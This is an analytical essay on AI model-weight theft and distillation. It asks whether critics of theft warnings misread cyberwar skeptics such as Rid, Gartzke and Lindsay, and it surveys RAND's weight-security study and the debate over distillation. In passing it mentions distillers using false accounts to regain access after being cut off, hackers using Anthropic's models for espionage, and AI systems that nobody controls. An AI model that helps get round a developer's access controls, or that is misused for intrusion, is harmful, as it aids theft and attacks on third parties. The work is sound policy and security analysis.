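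Stolen model weights may be much easier to put to use than stolen jet engine technology. They are more like the turbine software that Sinovel stole, because the thief can use them without understanding why they work. Someone with the weights, suitable software and enough advanced chips could run the model within days or weeks, and could then train it further for other purposes or use it to teach smaller models. But the chips might be hard to get in large numbers, especially under export controls, and serving millions of customers takes many more of them than running the model for a few hundred government analysts. The thief would also lack the training data, methods and experienced staff behind the model, and so might not be able to build its successor. Since developers replace their leading models every few months, the weights from a single theft could lose much of their commercial value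 within a year. But a government that wanted the model for one task, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, might need it for only a few weeks.

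## Whether critics of AI theft warnings cite the cyberwar literature

It would be a mistake to dismiss warnings about stolen AI technology by citing Rid or Gartzke as evidence that states rarely steal it, but there is no clear published case of anyone doing so. Nobody appears to have counted how critics use the cyberwar literature, and searches in late 2026 turned up only one near miss. The critics found in those searches mostly argue about law, the technical value of distillation, or who profits from the alarm. Some opponents of an AI race with China even base their case on theft being easy.

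### Two warnings

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to protect a leading model's weights from attackers, including the best-funded intelligence services. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. According to Irregular's summary, the researchers identified 38 attack methods. They usually included a method only if they found evidence that someone had used it against a real system, but they also accepted some that most of the experts who commented thought likely, or that several experts vouched for based on secret evidence.

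RAND also explained why weights are tempting to steal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but the study estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Still, a list of feasible attacks doesn't show whether a government will try them.

The other warning is more alarming. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, says that foreign adversaries are stealing the results of the American AI revolution. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, was one of the experts RAND consulted, so the two warnings are not entirely independent.

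People who warn of AI theft take much of their evidence from older industries. They cite a catalog of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese espionage and theft, and say that the United States failed to protect itself in every one. But a list of severe thefts can't show how often defenses work, because it omits the thefts that defenses prevented. They also say that Huawei filled the gap left by Nortel, a Canadian company that went bankrupt in 2009 after Chinese hackers had stolen from it. But Nortel had also been through the collapse of the telecommunications boom and an accounting scandal.

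Their evidence about AI is thinner. They mention Linwei Ding's 2024 indictment, although a jury had convicted him by the time the article appeared. They describe flaws researchers found in Nvidia's systems, but acknowledge there is no evidence that anyone exploited them first. They name no case in which a state stole a leading model's weights. They say that extracting weights through carefully chosen queries is "well within the demonstrated capabilities" of Chinese hackers, but don't say who demonstrated it. A critic could question all of this without mentioning cyberwar.

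### The nearest case

*AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defense institute RUSI, comes close to being an example, but is not quite one. Johansmeyer thought that fear of AI in cybersecurity was growing as fear of cyberwar had. By his account, the idea that cyberwar was coming persisted for nearly twenty years before Rid and Gartzke answered it, and many people kept believing it afterward. He worried that governments would treat AI as a security emergency before they had evidence that it was one.

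Johansmeyer correctly cites Rid for the claim that cyberwar has never happened and probably never will. He also quotes Gartzke for the claim that a cyberwar would break out only if a foreign power thought it could stand up to the American military. Gartzke wrote this about a cyber Pearl Harbor, so Johansmeyer's version is too broad. Russia, for example, didn't need to match the United States to use hacking against Georgia. But the citation fits Johansmeyer's main point, that people exaggerate the danger of attack. He also quotes James Lewis of CSIS, who said that, as analysis, cyber catastrophe is "entirely imaginary."

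Johansmeyer never mentions espionage or stolen technology. His own sources are a good reason not to extend his argument to theft. Lewis, for example, dismissed the prospect of catastrophe but still described Chinese spying as a new kind of conflict that did real damage.

The citations are less useful where Johansmeyer turns to human extinction. He counts the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has warned of extinction from AI, among the alarmists. Many people who share this fear have in mind AI systems that nobody controls. Gartzke's argument is about what governments would gain by attacking each other, so it has little bearing on that danger.

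Johansmeyer also objects that warnings about AI are full of words like "could" and "may", which he takes as a sign that people are extrapolating because they lack experience. Warnings about theft from technology firms do fairly well by this standard, because prosecutors and companies can point to cases. Warnings that a state will steal a leading model's weights do worse, because no such theft has been publicly confirmed. But the standard is rough, since anyone who warned in 2000 that hackers could copy the designs of a fighter aircraft would also have had to say "could".

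### A cyberwar skeptic on AI hype

Lindsay, a leading cyberwar skeptic, is also a critic of AI hype. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) attacks predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of thinking. Lindsay would be well placed to point out if the cyberwar debate had shown that fears of theft were overblown.

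The essay uses talk of cyber threats as an example of how people with something to sell inflate a danger, specifically the danger of "catastrophic warfare". It contrasts this with espionage, which it calls more pervasive but mundane. It makes no claim about the theft of AI technology.

Lindsay's view of AI is relevant to how much a thief could expect to gain. He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, and if leading models are overrated, stolen copies are worth less than people assume. But a model can be worth stealing without being AGI. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

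### Who profits from the alarm

Lindsay is also suspicious of the motives behind warnings about AI, because the companies and defense contractors that sell it benefit from fear of a Chinese victory. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case in much more detail. It recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

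The article argues that American officials have misread China. The Chinese government's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. This is a good reason to doubt that China is racing toward AGI. But the article doesn't discuss theft, and its argument wouldn't show how much China steals, because a government that wants every factory to use AI still has a reason to want good models cheaply.

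Other critics argue from the Cold War. Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, complains that foreign policy experts have forgotten game theory. He recalls that Richard Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defenses because both superpowers were safer if neither could block the other's missiles. He thinks a growing American lead in AI might similarly tempt China to strike first. This is an objection to seeking a large lead, and it would hold whether or not Chinese spies were reducing that lead.

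### Critics who think theft is easy

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) blames AI companies for turning AI into a contest between nations. But she also calls securing model weights "the most critical factor" in keeping the American advantage, and doubts that a private company could fully secure them even with government help. She worries that talk of a race will frighten China into spending more on AI, including on espionage, so in her view exaggerating the race could make theft more common.

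Several academic papers use theft as a reason not to race to AGI. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that a country can't count on a decisive lead if its rivals can steal the model. They cite RAND's study for the claim that AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by states. They write that people generally put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that stopping the most capable states takes level five.

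*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superhuman AI faces a dilemma. Rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in, but if they can't, a rival that sees itself falling behind may use military force. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments shouldn't give up safety rules for a lead that will last only months. Its evidence includes the leak of Meta's LLaMA model and the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, though neither is known to have been done by a state.

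These critics have a reason to emphasize theft, because their argument is stronger if secrets are hard to keep. Their criticism of the China threat does not imply that they are skeptical about theft.

### Critics of the word "theft"

The most direct critics of theft warnings write about distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks what property a distiller could be stealing. Copyright doesn't cover distillation, because distillation can't copy a model's code and American law doesn't recognize an AI system as the author of its answers. Patents don't cover it either, since collecting answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

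The closest precedent for calling distillation trade secret theft is a lawsuit in which a federal appeals court allowed a company to pursue a claim over the mass copying of its online life insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj thinks prosecutors would have a better chance with the main American anti-hacking law if they focused on the false accounts that distillers use to regain access after a developer cuts them off.

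Sokhansanj also asks how much distillation helps. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's best. He wants a government testing center to investigate before Congress does anything drastic.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helps build open models, tried to estimate the effect in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. His own team had used 20 billion tokens of similar material for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. The amount was therefore substantial, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model.

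But a model that trains on a stronger model's answers sometimes gets worse. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback. It has to make most of those attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert concluded that distillation was probably not crucial to the Chinese models' performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 blog post, similarly calls it helpful, especially for getting a model started on reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

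In a later Interconnects article, *The distillation panic*, Lambert objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because American academics and start-ups distill models too. He preferred to call what the Chinese companies did "jailbreaking or abuse". He still wanted it stopped, and thought this was important for keeping the American lead.

Lambert also relays the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that cutting Chinese developers off from distillation could help them in the long run, because if they become addicted to it, they may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Lindsay and Cheung made nearly the same argument about espionage in 2015. This would have been a good place to cite a cyberwar skeptic, but Lambert doesn't. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Xu's newsletter Interconnected, expresses less concern about dependence. It predicts that losing distillation would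 be only a temporary setback, and mostly for the smaller independent companies.

Chinese state media go further. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) accuses American politicians of trying to stigmatize Chinese AI, and CGTN (2025) says they have "repackaged" a routine practice as evidence of theft. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Accuses China of Industrial Scale Theft of AI Tech* accuses American companies of hypocrisy for training their own models on copyrighted work. These critics may be right about the politics and the hypocrisy, but the Chinese companies may still have used false accounts.

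### Seven critics compared

The table shows whether seven of these texts name a cyberwar skeptic and, if so, whether the citation is accurate.

| Text | What it thinks people exaggerate | Does it discuss theft of AI technology? | Does it name a cyberwar skeptic? | Does the cited work support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner, 2024 | The need for a race with China | Yes, and considers it a serious risk | No | – |
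| RUSI (Johansmeyer), 2025 | AI-enabled attacks and catastrophe | No | Yes, Rid and Gartzke, on cyberwar being unlikely | Yes, though Gartzke's claim was narrower |
| Lindsay, 2025 | AGI | No, only espionage in general | Written by one, but cites no others | – |
| Interconnects (Lambert), February 2026 | The benefit of distillation | Yes, as distillation | No | – |
| Interconnects (Lambert), May 2026 | The danger of distillation in general | Yes, as distillation | No | – |
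| Transformer, 2026 | China's pursuit of AGI | No | No | – |
| Sokhansanj, 2026 | The case for calling distillation theft | Yes, as distillation | No | – |

None of the seven cites a cyberwar skeptic as evidence that theft is rare, but we can't infer from this how common the mistake is. The texts came from an editor's suggestions, four web searches and a search of academic preprints, and only the preprint search looked for citations of Rid or Gartzke. Even a random sample of seven would be too small, because if a quarter of all such critics made the mistake, there would still be a 13 percent chance that the sample included none of them. People may also make the mistake mostly in conversation or on social media. The table also counts only skeptics named in a text, so it would miss a link to Gartzke's article that didn't mention him.

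Counting citations automatically wouldn't solve the problem, because a bibliography doesn't show why an author cited a work. For example, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists a work by Rid on cyberweapons in its references, but that entry alone doesn't show whether the paper cites it to make a point about weapons, spying or something else.

### Sound and unsound citations

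Rid argued that no cyberattack has been an act of war, which is not a claim about theft. His work sounds relevant to theft only when it is summarized loosely, as showing that experts exaggerate cyber threats. Citing him to show that theft is rare would misrepresent his article, which calls espionage a booming activity. Gartzke would also be a poor source for that claim, since he took frequent spying for granted.

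Lindsay is a sound source for doubts about whether thieves benefit from what they steal. Lohn gives a current example. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are hard to build even with stolen designs. Keeping one running takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads.

But Lohn also thinks this obstacle is shrinking. Companies are digitizing more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and hackers can then copy it. So a critic who cites Lindsay's 2015 article should explain why its argument still applies.

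Gartzke is a sound source for the point that being able to do harm is different from having a reason to. That point is a fair reply to anyone who treats RAND's list of possible attacks as a forecast. It also applies to some opponents of the race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* says that competitors "may always catch up simply by stealing" a model's weights, provided they have the skill to use and improve the model. Being able to steal the weights would not mean that they had a reason to.

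Lohn's testimony suggests that this objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. He told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. China blocks American AI services, and it hadn't bought the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. But in April 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Lohn concluded that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. He added that AI companies were even more attractive targets because of their backlogs of undisclosed software flaws.

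### When spying becomes an "assault"

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating ordinary spying as a sign that a destructive attack is coming, and Heiding and Inglis come close to it. Their article opens with a Chinese campaign from September 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's models to target about thirty organizations. They call it an "assault upon U.S. infrastructure" and soon warn that Iran-aligned hackers may attack American data centers and financial networks. But Anthropic described the campaign as espionage against targets around the world, and said the hackers got into only a few of them.

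Anthropic added to the confusion by also calling the campaign a "large-scale cyberattack", since people use "cyberattack" for both copying files and destroying them. Lohn described the campaign more calmly, writing that the hackers used the "same boring old tools and techniques" but that AI let them try many approaches. He thought the risk that AI would greatly increase China's ability to break into networks was real but still "more hypothetical than realized".

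Heiding and Inglis don't claim that the spying proves a catastrophe is coming, so this description is misleading but not a clear example of the mistake. The description matters, though, because they want Washington to declare large-scale theft of AI technology a "strategic attack" and to respond, if necessary, by disrupting the thief's infrastructure. They also write about looting and "the spoils of modern conquest". A critic could soundly cite Rid here, because he objected to using the language of war for spying.

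There is better evidence that Chinese hackers are preparing destructive attacks. In 2024, American agencies warned about intrusions into energy and water networks. They expected sabotage partly because the hackers' targets and behavior didn't look like ordinary espionage.
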